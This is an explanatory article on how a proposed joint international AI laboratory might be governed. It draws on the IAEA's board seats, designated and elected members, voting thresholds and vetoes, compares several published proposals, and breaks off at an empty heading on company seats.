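# Governing an international joint AI laboratory: the IAEA model, board seats, vetoes and voting by risk

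## What is a joint international AI laboratory, and why compare it to the IAEA?

A joint international AI laboratory is a research facility that several states own and govern together to develop or study advanced artificial intelligence. For the most dangerous kinds of research, it is still only a proposal. Most versions of the proposal date from 2023 or later and start from the worry that companies and countries racing to build the most capable general-purpose systems (frontier AI) have reason to skimp on safety, and that the effects of a serious mistake would cross borders. Supporters want to move the riskiest work out of this race and into one shared institution.

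The members would pool computing power and research staff, the scarce inputs to frontier AI. The laboratory would use them for work that its members consider too dangerous to leave to competitors under pressure. It would train systems whose abilities nobody can predict, test whether a model could help someone design a pathogen or could evade shutdown, and look for safer ways to build such systems. The members would then share the results.

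Some of the laboratory's results would be safer to share than others. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expect the first products to be scientific findings, for example in medicine, which can be shared with one more country at almost no cost. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work.) Safety research is riskier to share. If the laboratory found a way to get today's performance out of a much smaller and more constrained model, anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing model might end up with something far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet the laboratory's research before releasing it, even to researchers from member countries. Somebody would then have to decide what the laboratory may publish as well as what it may train, and member states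 will want to know who makes those decisions.

### An inspectorate, a laboratory and a council

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did much to popularize the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that any AI effort above some threshold of capability or computing power would probably need "something like an IAEA". They meant an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That paper forecasts several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency.

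An authority of that kind builds nothing. Elsewhere in the same post, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever floated something much closer to a joint laboratory: major governments could set up a project that many of the current efforts would become part of. The two ideas have been running together ever since, and "IAEA for AI" can now mean any of three institutions:

- an inspectorate, which checks what other people build;
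- a laboratory, which does the building and the research itself;
- a council, which sets the rules for both, including how much risk is acceptable.

The IAEA is mainly an inspectorate. Quartz describes it as promoting the safe and peaceful use of nuclear energy among more than 170 member countries and helping to ensure that they keep to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, with a mixed record on the spread of nuclear technology. It also holds some sensitive material itself, in a nuclear fuel bank. But CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, are better models for shared research.

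The IAEA offers a joint AI laboratory a model of governance. Its board of states decides on matters involving a dangerous technology that a few members have mastered and most have not. The board reserves some seats for the most technically advanced members, and the wider membership elects the others. A joint AI laboratory would have the same uneven spread of expertise among its members. The analogy concerns who sits on the board and how they vote, so it can hold even though the two institutions would do quite different work.

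*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a discussion paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, keeps the three functions apart. It proposes a political council, an agency that sets standards and monitors compliance, and a laboratory, plus a scientific commission and an adjudicator for disputes. The laboratory may train a system above the ceiling for licensed companies only if the agency recommends it, the council authorises it and the potential global benefits justify it. The council is effectively the laboratory's board, meaning the body of state representatives that takes its main decisions. The separation seems worth having, because if one organisation both built and inspected the systems, its inspectors would be auditing their own colleagues.

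Governments have so far shown more interest in the inspectorate than in a joint laboratory. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could exist without a joint laboratory.

### Would it be the only one?

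The proposals differ most on whether anyone else could do the same work. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the *Financial Times* a month before OpenAI's post, the technology investor Ian Hogarth (2023) described a thought experiment he called "the Island". Experts would work on the most powerful systems inside a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Every other attempt to build such systems would be illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only when it was provably safe. Hogarth cited CERN as the precedent for handing potentially dangerous research to an intergovernmental body and removing the profit motive.

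CERN is an awkward precedent for banning rival research, though, because hardly anybody could afford to build another Large Hadron Collider, so no ban is needed. Several AI companies already own the equipment for frontier research, so a monopoly in AI would need a law and a way of enforcing it.

MAGIC is the most explicit attempt to provide both. Hausenloy and colleagues would make their consortium the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would impose a moratorium on everyone else. In 2023 they suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) per training run. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block anything larger, and would use export controls to keep specialised chips away from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection,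 could continue. Since better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, the consortium would have to keep lowering the limit.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a joint laboratory rather than relying on inspectors because an audit of a finished model comes too late if the model can acquire dangerous abilities during training. Overseers therefore need to be present during training and able to abort it. This supports tight control over training, but it does not by itself show that only one laboratory should do it. Inspectors permanently stationed in each company's data centre could also abort a run if they had the authority. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and they allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. They treat IAEA-style auditing as a possible complement to MAGIC, and leave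 aside whether the moratorium is politically feasible.

The MAGIC proposal also doesn't specify board seats or a voting rule. It comes closest when it suggests that many countries could take part in the moratorium while only a few took part in the most advanced research, which would leave some members much better informed than others.

The 2024 CIGI design also gives the laboratory exclusive rights, but bases them on assessed risk, with computing power as one of several proxies. Licensed companies could build systems of manageable risk, only the laboratory could build systems one step riskier, and nobody could build the riskiest systems until safety methods improved. A later proposal, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, attributes most of the gains to combining a legal or de facto monopoly with safeguards against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. It is modelled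 on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation.

A joint laboratory could operate without a monopoly. It could follow the model of CERN or ITER and give safety researchers more computing power than they could obtain alone, while companies continued as before. This would be far easier to set up but would do much less about the AI race.

Europe is now setting up a joint laboratory to compete in frontier AI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with initial funding of over €1 billion, due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), seven countries launched it in Paris as a non-profit, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. Its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on American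 and Chinese providers. The venture shows that states will pool money and computing time for frontier AI, at least when they aim to catch up, but it offers no evidence on whether they would do so to hold back.

### CIGI's case, and the national alternative

In the 2024 paper, the one direct reason Cass-Beggs and colleagues give for confining a class of AI systems to a joint laboratory is that competition can lead companies or countries to cut corners on safety. Two broader arguments also support doing so. The first is that no government can protect its own citizens from an AI disaster that begins abroad, so each has a stake in how the others behave. The second is that a few people in a handful of companies are now making choices that could affect everyone, without a mandate from those affected.

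The two broader arguments support some form of international control, and a good inspectorate under a representative council might satisfy both. Only the argument about racing supports a laboratory in particular, and it works only if the main racers join, because if the United States or China stayed out, the laboratory would be one more competitor.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues also describe two possible futures. If capabilities advance slowly and safety research goes well, few or no models would need to be in the laboratory. If capabilities advance quickly and nobody has a reliable way to control them, many models would need to be there, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful systems it could. Some of the board's most important decisions would then be not to use equipment its members had paid for.

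CIGI then published *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which sets out the laboratory's functions and goals and compares it with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which a single country would pursue AGI for itself. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, had used a similar label in 2024 when it urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

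A national project is attractive because it answers to one government, so it can decide quickly, and has one security service to guard one set of secrets. Security matters a great deal. The same 2025 work cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. A joint laboratory could have government protection too, but it would admit staff from several countries, perhaps rival ones.

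But a national project gives every rival government a reason to start its own. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that both countries would do better to back the world's best AI laboratory together. Which model one prefers probably depends on whether a leak from a shared laboratory seems more likely than an accident in a race between separate ones.

The 2025 CIGI paper bases its proposals for the joint laboratory's working practices on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists handle the deadliest pathogens. These facilities are a sensible guide to containment and to what staff should do when something goes wrong. But most belong to a single country, so they offer little guidance on how governments that distrust each other could run a laboratory together. The IAEA is a more useful comparison for that purpose.

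### How a board of five would vote

An invented board can illustrate the few terms needed to follow the arguments about voting. Five states, A to E, have one vote each. The laboratory's staff ask the board for permission to train a new model, and all five states vote.

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (more than half) | 3 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 4 | 2 |
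| Three quarters | 4 | 2 |
| Unanimity | 5 | 1 |

A supermajority is any required share above one half, such as two thirds. The last column gives the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. If a board has *n* members and approval takes *k* votes, the blocking minority is *n* − *k* + 1. Two thirds and three quarters both round up to four votes here. On a board of 20, they would require 14 and 15 votes, with blocking minorities of seven and six.

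A veto is the right of a single member to defeat a proposal however the others vote. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, but a charter can also give vetoes to only some members. Suppose A and B have advanced AI programmes and hold vetoes on a five-member board that otherwise decides by simple majority. Approval then requires A, B and at least one other state, so a proposal with four votes in favour still fails if A votes against it. A's veto does not let it pass a proposal on its own, since it still needs two more votes.

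The default is what happens when a vote fails, and it can matter more than the size of the majority required. Suppose a five-member board needs four votes to pass a motion, and it votes three to two in favour of training a model. The motion fails, so training is not allowed to start. Now suppose the model is already running, tests turn up something alarming, and the board votes three to two to shut it down. That motion also fails, so the model keeps running. The same four-vote rule blocks a risky action in the first case and a precaution in the second. If permission to run the model instead lapsed every six months unless four states voted to renew it, the two states opposed to a shutdown would not have had enough votes to keep it running.

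## How does the IAEA make decisions?

The IAEA's board has 35 members and decides most questions by simple majority. No member has a veto. The main rules are in the IAEA Statute and the *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*. Only the member states together can change the Statute, which is the treaty that founded the agency in 1957. The *Rules and Procedures* fills in the detail, and the Board can amend it on its own.

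### The Conference, the Board and the secretariat

All member states belong to the General Conference, which meets once a year (Article V). It elects most of the Board, admits new members, approves the budget and votes on changes to the Statute. It can debate anything within the agency's remit, but on most subjects it can only make recommendations. It can reject the Board's proposed budget and explain why, but then it has to wait for the Board to submit a new one.

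The Board of Governors makes most of the decisions. Article VI of the IAEA Statute gives it authority to carry out the agency's functions, so it approves nuclear projects that members want help with, judges whether states have broken their commitments, and appoints the Director General. Its meetings are private unless it decides otherwise. Any Board member can call a meeting, normally with three days' notice, and a state outside the Board can call one about an urgent matter arising from inspections.

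The Director General heads the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, for a four-year term. The Conference must approve the appointment, and the Board can give the Director General orders (Article VII). The Director General has no vote, but drafts the Board's agenda and the first version of the budget, hires the staff, and passes on what inspectors find. The governors therefore depend on the secretariat for much of what they know. Article VII forbids the staff to take instructions from any government, and member states agree not to try to influence them.

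### How a state gets a seat

Article VI fills the Board in three steps:

1. At least 60 days before the annual Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that includes producing source materials such as uranium.
2. The Board compares those ten with a list of eight regions. For each region that has none of the ten, it adds that region's most advanced member.
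3. At the Conference, the whole membership elects 22 more states.

The second step currently adds three states, which makes 13 designated seats. The number could in theory be as low as ten, if every region had a state in the top ten, or as high as 17, if all ten came from the same region.

The elected seats follow regional quotas:

| Region | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
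| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |
| Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or Far East | 1 |
| Africa, Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |

Designated members serve for one year and elected members serve for two. The elected terms overlap, so the Conference fills 11 seats each year. In September 2026 it chose Angola, Brazil, Greece, Honduras, Kuwait, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Slovakia and Sweden, according to Yicai's *国际原子能机构新增11个理事会成员国* (2026). A state in one of the 20 elected seats reserved for a single region cannot be re-elected to the same kind of seat for the next term. The Board can designate the same state every year, so designated seats are more secure despite their shorter term.

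The Statute began to guarantee some regions more than one elected seat after an informal understanding failed. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership based on the agency's archives, reports that the original Statute reserved one of the ten elected seats for each region except North America and left the other three unassigned. According to South Africa's delegation, the negotiators had privately agreed that one of the unassigned seats would go to Africa and the Middle East, then a single region, giving it two elected seats. At the first election in 1957, Egypt won a seat but Morocco did not. In 1961 the Conference approved an amendment guaranteeing the region three seats, but at the same session it again elected no African state. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend without a vote, an arrangement that a few governors called "second-class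 membership". The guarantee took effect in 1963.

Regional groups now usually agree whose turn it is before the Conference votes. But groups can refuse new members, and a state without a group cannot stand for election. Twelve states still had no group in September 2026. Kazakhstan had been without one for three decades when it announced in 2025 that it would run for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill. After negotiations on the floor of the Conference, the Far East group admitted Kazakhstan.

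### The members that rarely leave

The designated seats have rarely changed hands. In 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were designated as the most advanced states, and Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan as the most advanced in their regions. All ten also held designated seats in 1973, alongside West Germany and Italy. As early as 1969, the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members". China received a designated seat when it joined in 1984.

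Latin America's designated seat has alternated between Brazil and Argentina. Brazil held it in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973, and in 1963 and 1973 the other country held an elected seat. The two seem to have kept this arrangement. Argentina won an elected seat in 2024 (IAEA, 2024), and Brazil was on the Board for 2025–26 (IAEA, 2025) without having won either of the previous two elections, so it must have held a designated seat. In September 2026 Brazil won an elected seat just as Argentina's elected term was ending, so the two were probably swapping again. Two neighbours can both stay on the Board almost permanently this way because the ban on re-election covers only consecutive terms in the same category.

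The Statute does not define "most advanced", and attempts to agree on a measure have failed. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to apportion seats, including by population, nuclear power development, research capability and financial contributions. It concluded that no single factor was enough. In the 1990s an expert group got fairly wide support for a list of criteria but could not agree on how to weight them. The outgoing Board still makes the decision, and more than a third of its members hold designated seats themselves.

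States have argued about this arrangement since the first drafts. In 1956 Belgium, then a major uranium producer, argued that producers deserved seats by right because the agency could not exist without their contributions. India warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create a "colonial situation". Both had a point, because the agency needed materials and expertise that only a few states could supply, but a state outside the top ranks is now much less likely to be on the Board than it was at the start. Mayhew cites Egypt's figures of 23 seats for 60 members in 1957 and 34 seats for 103 members in 1973. The agency now has about 180 members, and the share on the Board has fallen from 38% in 1957 to 19%.

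### How the votes work

Each member state has one vote in the Conference and, if it has a seat, one on the Board. A state that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote unless the Conference accepts that it couldn't pay (Article XIX).

| Decision | Who decides | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most matters, including approving a project or finding a violation | Board | More than half |
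| Size of the budget | Board, then Conference | Two thirds in each |
| Appointing the Director General | Board, with the Conference's approval | Two thirds of the Board |
| Reopening a decision within four months | Board | Two thirds |
| Suspending a member's rights | Conference, if the Board recommends it | Two thirds of the Conference |
| Amending the Statute | Conference, then each government | Two thirds of the Conference, then acceptance by two thirds of all members |

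Under Rule 38, a governor who abstains is "considered as not voting", so all the voting majorities count only votes for and against. In September 2005, for example, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear safeguards obligations by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions (IAEA, 2005). The motion needed only a simple majority of the 23 votes that counted, which was 12. Even a two-thirds majority would have required just 16. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, the threshold would have been 24 and the motion would have failed.

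A government can abstain to avoid endorsing a resolution without doing much to stop it. A single vote in favor could carry a motion if everyone else abstained, as long as two thirds of the governors were present. A motion fails if the vote is tied.

If all 35 Board members vote, 18 can pass an ordinary motion. A motion that needs a two-thirds majority takes 24 votes, so 12 members can block it. Governments pay attention to this blocking power. In 1985, Belgium backed a plan for a larger Board partly because it preserved the "blocking third", and Belgium thought no reform had a chance without it.

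No state can block a decision alone. In November 2022, the Board adopted a resolution calling on Russia to withdraw its personnel from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, although Russia and China voted against it (Interfax, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution calling on Russia to withdraw*, 2022). Having no single-state veto is fairly unusual for a body that handles security matters. Forethought's informal review, *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), found that security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity.

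The IAEA's voting thresholds also depend little on how dangerous a decision is. When a member asks for help with a nuclear project, Article XI requires the Board to consider whether the project's health and safety standards are adequate, but a simple majority can approve it. A two-thirds majority is required mainly for decisions about money, the appointment of the Director General and changes to the rules. The Board could extend this requirement to riskier decisions without amending the treaty, because Article VI lets a simple majority add categories of decision that need two thirds. Removing the requirement for appointing the Director General would be harder, because the Board would have to amend its own rules, which takes a two-thirds vote.

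### Consensus, and what happens without it

Governments usually try to avoid a vote. The chair consults the regional groups and looks for a text that nobody will oppose. This can work quickly. In 1984, the Board recommended creating China's seat "unanimously and even without any discussion".

Consensus can also give determined minorities much more power than the voting rules do. In 1970 the Conference enlarged the Board by a vote of 54 to nine, with 13 abstentions. The next attempt to add elected seats began in 1977 and took 22 years to produce a text. Every year or so, the Conference asked the Board to keep consulting. By the mid-1990s the Board's chair assumed that only consensus could settle the matter, and the chair's 1997 package failed when African states and Morocco submitted their own proposals. The Conference could legally have decided by a two-thirds vote at any point, but the states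 that lost could then have declined to ratify the result.

Agreement has recently become harder to reach. At the 2025 Conference, members adopted a disputed resolution on the Zaporizhzhia plant, while Iran, Russia and China withdrew their own draft under American pressure (NEI Magazine's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* (2025)). According to Russia's mission in Vienna, the Conference failed in September 2026 to agree on any of the five resolutions it customarily passes to set priorities for safeguards, safety, technical cooperation and other work (RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026)). The agency can carry on without these resolutions because its powers come from the Statute, but the secretariat gets less guidance from member states.

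### The amendment that never took effect

The long negotiation ended on October 1, 1999, when the Conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. Designated seats would rise from 13 to 18, and elected seats from 22 to 25. As of September 2026, the amendment was still not in force.

One obstacle is ratification, which requires two thirds of all members to accept the amendment. By June 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had accepted, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The required number rises as states join the agency, and in 2007 it was 96. Four states accepted in the two years before the 2025 count. At that rate, the remaining 52 acceptances would take another 26 years, even if no more states joined.

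The states that already have secure seats seem only partly responsible for the delay. The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia have not accepted the amendment, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Canada have. Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria, three of the five countries that began the campaign in 1977, have not accepted it either. Some governments now regard the 1999 deal as out of date, and many may see little reason to spend time in parliament on it.

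The other obstacle is a list assigning every member to a region. Arab states had objected to any arrangement that would put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia group before a regional peace. To meet that concern, the 1999 text requires 90% of those voting to approve the list, first in the Board and then in the Conference. If all 35 governors voted, four could block it. When Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed, some replied that the mere existence of one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several drafts.

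### When a state breaks the rules

Under Article XII, inspectors report any violation they find to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to correct the violation and must report the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

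These penalties matter most to a state that depends on the agency's help. A state with its own nuclear industry loses less from them, and it can also leave the agency.

The Board must report non-compliance to the Security Council, but Article XII sets no deadline, so the Board can delay a referral while diplomacy continues. It found Iran non-compliant on June 12, 2025, by 19 votes to three, but did not adopt a resolution reporting Iran to the Council until the following year (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*).

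Unlike the IAEA, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force. Its substantive decisions need votes from nine of its 15 members and no vote against from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. All five also sit on the IAEA Board, where they can be outvoted. Russia and China could not stop the Board's 2022 resolution on Zaporizhzhia, but either could have vetoed an attempt to enforce it through the Council. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have removed the veto over punishing violations, but the IAEA's founders left it in place.

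A joint AI laboratory that copied this arrangement could find by majority vote that a powerful member had broken the rules, and then be unable to do much about it. The finding might still be useful because it would give other governments a common basis for acting on their own.

### The agency's own laboratories

The IAEA runs laboratories in Austria and Monaco. Some analyse samples that inspectors collect at nuclear sites. Others use radiation and isotopes for purposes such as breeding hardier crops, sterilising insect pests, checking the doses that hospitals give cancer patients, and tracking pollution in the sea. They don't develop weapons or compete to build the most powerful reactor.

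The Statute would permit more ambitious work, since Article III allows the agency to acquire any plant or equipment useful for its functions when what is otherwise available is inadequate. In 1953 President Eisenhower had proposed an international agency that would allocate nuclear material for peaceful uses, and the founders expected the IAEA to hold large stocks of it. Article IX therefore requires the agency to spread its stocks geographically, so that no country or region has a large concentration.

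Article XII of the IAEA Statute makes the agency's inspectors responsible for checking its own operations as well as those of member states, so they audit their own colleagues. This is probably tolerable because the IAEA's laboratories mostly handle small samples and do agricultural research. The 2024 CIGI design avoids this conflict of interest by keeping the laboratory separate from the inspecting agency.

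## Who would sit on the laboratory's board, and for how long?

The IAEA's board has 35 seats for about 180 members, so it has to ration them. Most proposals for a joint AI laboratory start with far fewer members, and a small group can give every member a permanent seat. The laboratory would need rotation rules only once it had more members than seats, and very little of the writing on AI discusses that stage.

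In their 2025 paper, Cass-Beggs and colleagues take Biosafety Level 4 facilities as a model, but those facilities offer little guidance on how states should divide the board's seats.

### Governments vote, experts advise

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a board in far more detail. Written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, it proposes a European laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose AI without a worldwide monopoly. The founders would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would nominate one political representative to a Member Representative Board, and a supermajority would have to approve the nominee. If every eligible country joined, the board would have 33 national members, almost as many as the IAEA's.

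The approval vote is unusual. At the IAEA, a government with a seat picks its own governor. Petropoulos and colleagues want representatives to have broad support, but the vote would also let a minority of countries leave a paying member without a representative. If approval required two thirds of 33 votes, 12 countries could block a nominee.

The national representatives would appoint, and could replace, the laboratory's Executive Director. They would also decide on expansion and approve major decisions to scale up or share a model. The weight of each country's vote could depend partly on how much it had invested. The European Commission might get an extra seat to break ties, although ties would be rare if votes had different weights.

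Two boards of independent experts would advise them:

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and publish part of what it found. It could also draft a plan for tightening the laboratory's governance when AI reached certain thresholds.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release. It would help write the safety rules and check that the laboratory followed them.

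The national representatives would choose the first members of both boards, and neither would answer to the Executive Director.

The experts on the Scaling and Deployment Board would formally have only an advisory role. The board would propose scaling decisions and the national representatives would approve them, so the experts' power depends on whether anyone else could propose one. If only the board could, the experts could stop a project by never proposing it. If the Executive Director could go directly to the national representatives, the experts could only object.

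*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of mid-sized AI powers, without the United States or China. Member states would oversee it, and appointed leaders would run it with enough autonomy to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed some earlier international projects. The memo leaves the founding states to decide how many seats there would be, who would appoint the leaders, how members would vote and whether outside experts would advise them.

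That caution is understandable, since governments may be more willing to join if they can help write the rules. The difficult part is deciding which matters the leaders must bring to the governments. Petropoulos and colleagues do propose a division in which the Executive Director's team runs daily operations and reports every quarter, while the board keeps the high-stakes strategic decisions.

The MAGIC proposal has no board either, but it gives more detail on choosing researchers. Hausenloy and colleagues propose selecting them for expertise, after security checks and a review of conflicts of interest, with as much international representation as possible. They don't say who would choose them. Whoever did would have real power, because many member states might have no researchers inside the laboratory and would depend on the states that did.

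Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a board seat for any country that provides more than 1% of the investment, presumably for as long as it keeps its stake. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founders would hold 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. If those eight divided their 15% by size of economy, New Zealand, one of the founders, would probably fall below the 1% threshold and have no seat.

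*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the smallest board. The proposed treaty would start with an Executive Council of only the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib want those two countries to back a laboratory, which could have a board of the same size. With one vote each, neither country could outvote the other.

### Who counts as "most advanced" in AI?

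A laboratory with a larger membership could copy the IAEA's method by designating the most advanced states, adding the most advanced state from each region still unrepresented, and letting the whole membership elect the rest. If, for example, the charter reserved six seats for the most advanced states and used the IAEA's eight regions, the list of designated states would depend heavily on how the charter measured advancement.

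| Measure | States with the best claim to the six seats | Some that would miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | United States, China, then probably four of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan | Netherlands, Taiwan |
| Frontier models released | United States, China, possibly France | Germany, Japan, South Korea |
| Role in chip supply | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | China, France, Canada |

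Computing capacity is the easiest of these to count. Abecassis and colleagues use October 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group, given in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. The United States had about 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries only 79,000 combined. A country could therefore reach third place with a single large project. The EU plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips, and any one of them would probably have more capacity than those six countries combined had in 2025. A count by location would also reward a country for hosting data centres that foreign companies own.

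Only the United States and China clearly qualify on frontier models. Abecassis and colleagues describe the models of Mistral, a French company, as somewhat below the frontier but comparable, so a generous board might designate France. Three of the six seats would still be empty. Britain could be near the top of the list or missing from it, depending on whether the board assigns Google DeepMind to Britain, where it has its headquarters, or to the United States, where its parent company is based.

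The chip list looks very different. Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Adding the United States, which designs the leading AI chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures them, brings the list to six states and leaves out China. China could reply that the IAEA's test includes producing raw materials, and that China refines most of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips.

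Taiwan's place on the list would cause a bigger dispute. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Taiwan's semiconductor industry has the highest market value of any in the sample. But most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities through a three-way agreement with the United States. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. A board that ranked states by their role in chip supply would therefore place Taiwan near the top, but it probably couldn't give Taiwan a seat.

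All three lists cover only North America, Western Europe and the Far East. The IAEA's regional step would then add one state from each of the other five regions, whereas at the IAEA today it adds three states. Brazil, South Africa and India would be plausible choices, and Eastern Europe's seat might go to Russia. If the board measured technical standing by counting frontier models, only two or three states would earn seats that way, fewer than the five added by region.

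It might be easier to reserve two seats for each of the three measures than to combine them into one score, though a combined score might seem fairer. Nobody would then have to decide how much a data centre should count relative to a chip factory. The 2026 study of middle powers used a combined score to check its choice of countries, counting six groups of factors equally, including economic weight, defence, computing infrastructure and democracy. Equal weights are good enough for choosing a research sample, but governments competing for seats would argue over every weight, as the IAEA's experts did in the 1990s, and China would be unlikely to accept a score that rewarded democracy.

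Some measures would also work badly once the laboratory existed. Giving seats to states that release frontier models would give governments another reason to race. If the laboratory had a monopoly on frontier training, no state could release a new frontier model, and the states that qualified before the monopoly might keep their seats indefinitely. Chip supply is probably the most durable of the three measures, because the laboratory would still need chips and the leading suppliers could change.

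The IAEA's outgoing board chooses the designated states, but a new laboratory has no outgoing board. Its founding treaty would have to name the first designated states or specify who would pick them. Those states would then help decide each year whether they still qualified.

### How long should a seat last?

In a hypothetical laboratory, 60 states take turns in 12 elected seats. The laboratory replaces part of its board every year, as the IAEA does, and no state serves again until all the others have had a turn.

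| Length of term | New members each year | Average experience just after an election | How often each state gets a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 | 6 months | Every 10 years |
| 4 years | 3 | 18 months | Every 20 years |
| 6 years | 2 | 2½ years | Every 30 years |

Each state spends a fifth of its time on the board, however long the terms are. Longer terms produce more experienced members, but they make some states wait decades for a first turn. This is a serious drawback for an AI laboratory, which might make its most important decisions in its first few years.

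Short terms rotate the seats among countries faster, but they also help the designated states. A country that had held a designated seat for 20 years would know the staff, the procedures and the history of each dispute, while its elected colleagues would have served for six months on average. Elected members on short terms can be too inexperienced to challenge the designated ones. Long terms favour whoever wins the early elections.

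Staggering the terms helps with continuity. If all 12 four-year terms ended on the same day, none of the new elected members would have taken part in the previous board's decisions. With staggered terms, nine of the 12 would stay on each year. But the membership would need three annual elections to replace a majority of the 12, even if it had lost confidence in all of them.

Giving a state a longer term would not necessarily keep expertise on the board, because its government could still change its representative every year. A charter could ask governments to keep their representatives in place for a minimum period, without lengthening any state's term. Technical knowledge also goes out of date quickly. An expert who began a six-year term at the end of 2020, for example, would have started almost two years before ChatGPT appeared.

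Petropoulos and colleagues suggest staggered terms for both of their expert boards, but don't say how long the terms should be. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, and the national representatives would have to approve them. This would preserve experience and make it harder for governments to pack the board with allies. But people tend to choose successors who think as they do, so a mistaken view of the laboratory's risks could outlast the members who first held it. The national representatives would appoint the Scaling and Deployment Board directly, so they could correct or pressure it more easily.

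Rotating board seats could also make it harder to secure long-term funding. Petropoulos and colleagues note that countries joining the original CERN commit to paying for at least seven years, and they suggest similar long-term commitments for the AI laboratory. Governments might be unwilling to pay for seven years in return for two years on the board. This problem doesn't arise in their design because every full member has a representative.

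The whole arrangement could also be temporary. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a permanent agreement would replace the interim one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. A fixed date would force members to renegotiate the allocation of seats, whereas the IAEA has been trying to change its own since 1999. But the states with the most votes would still have the most influence over the new agreement, and the treaty would need a default in case negotiations failed.

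### Should companies have seats?

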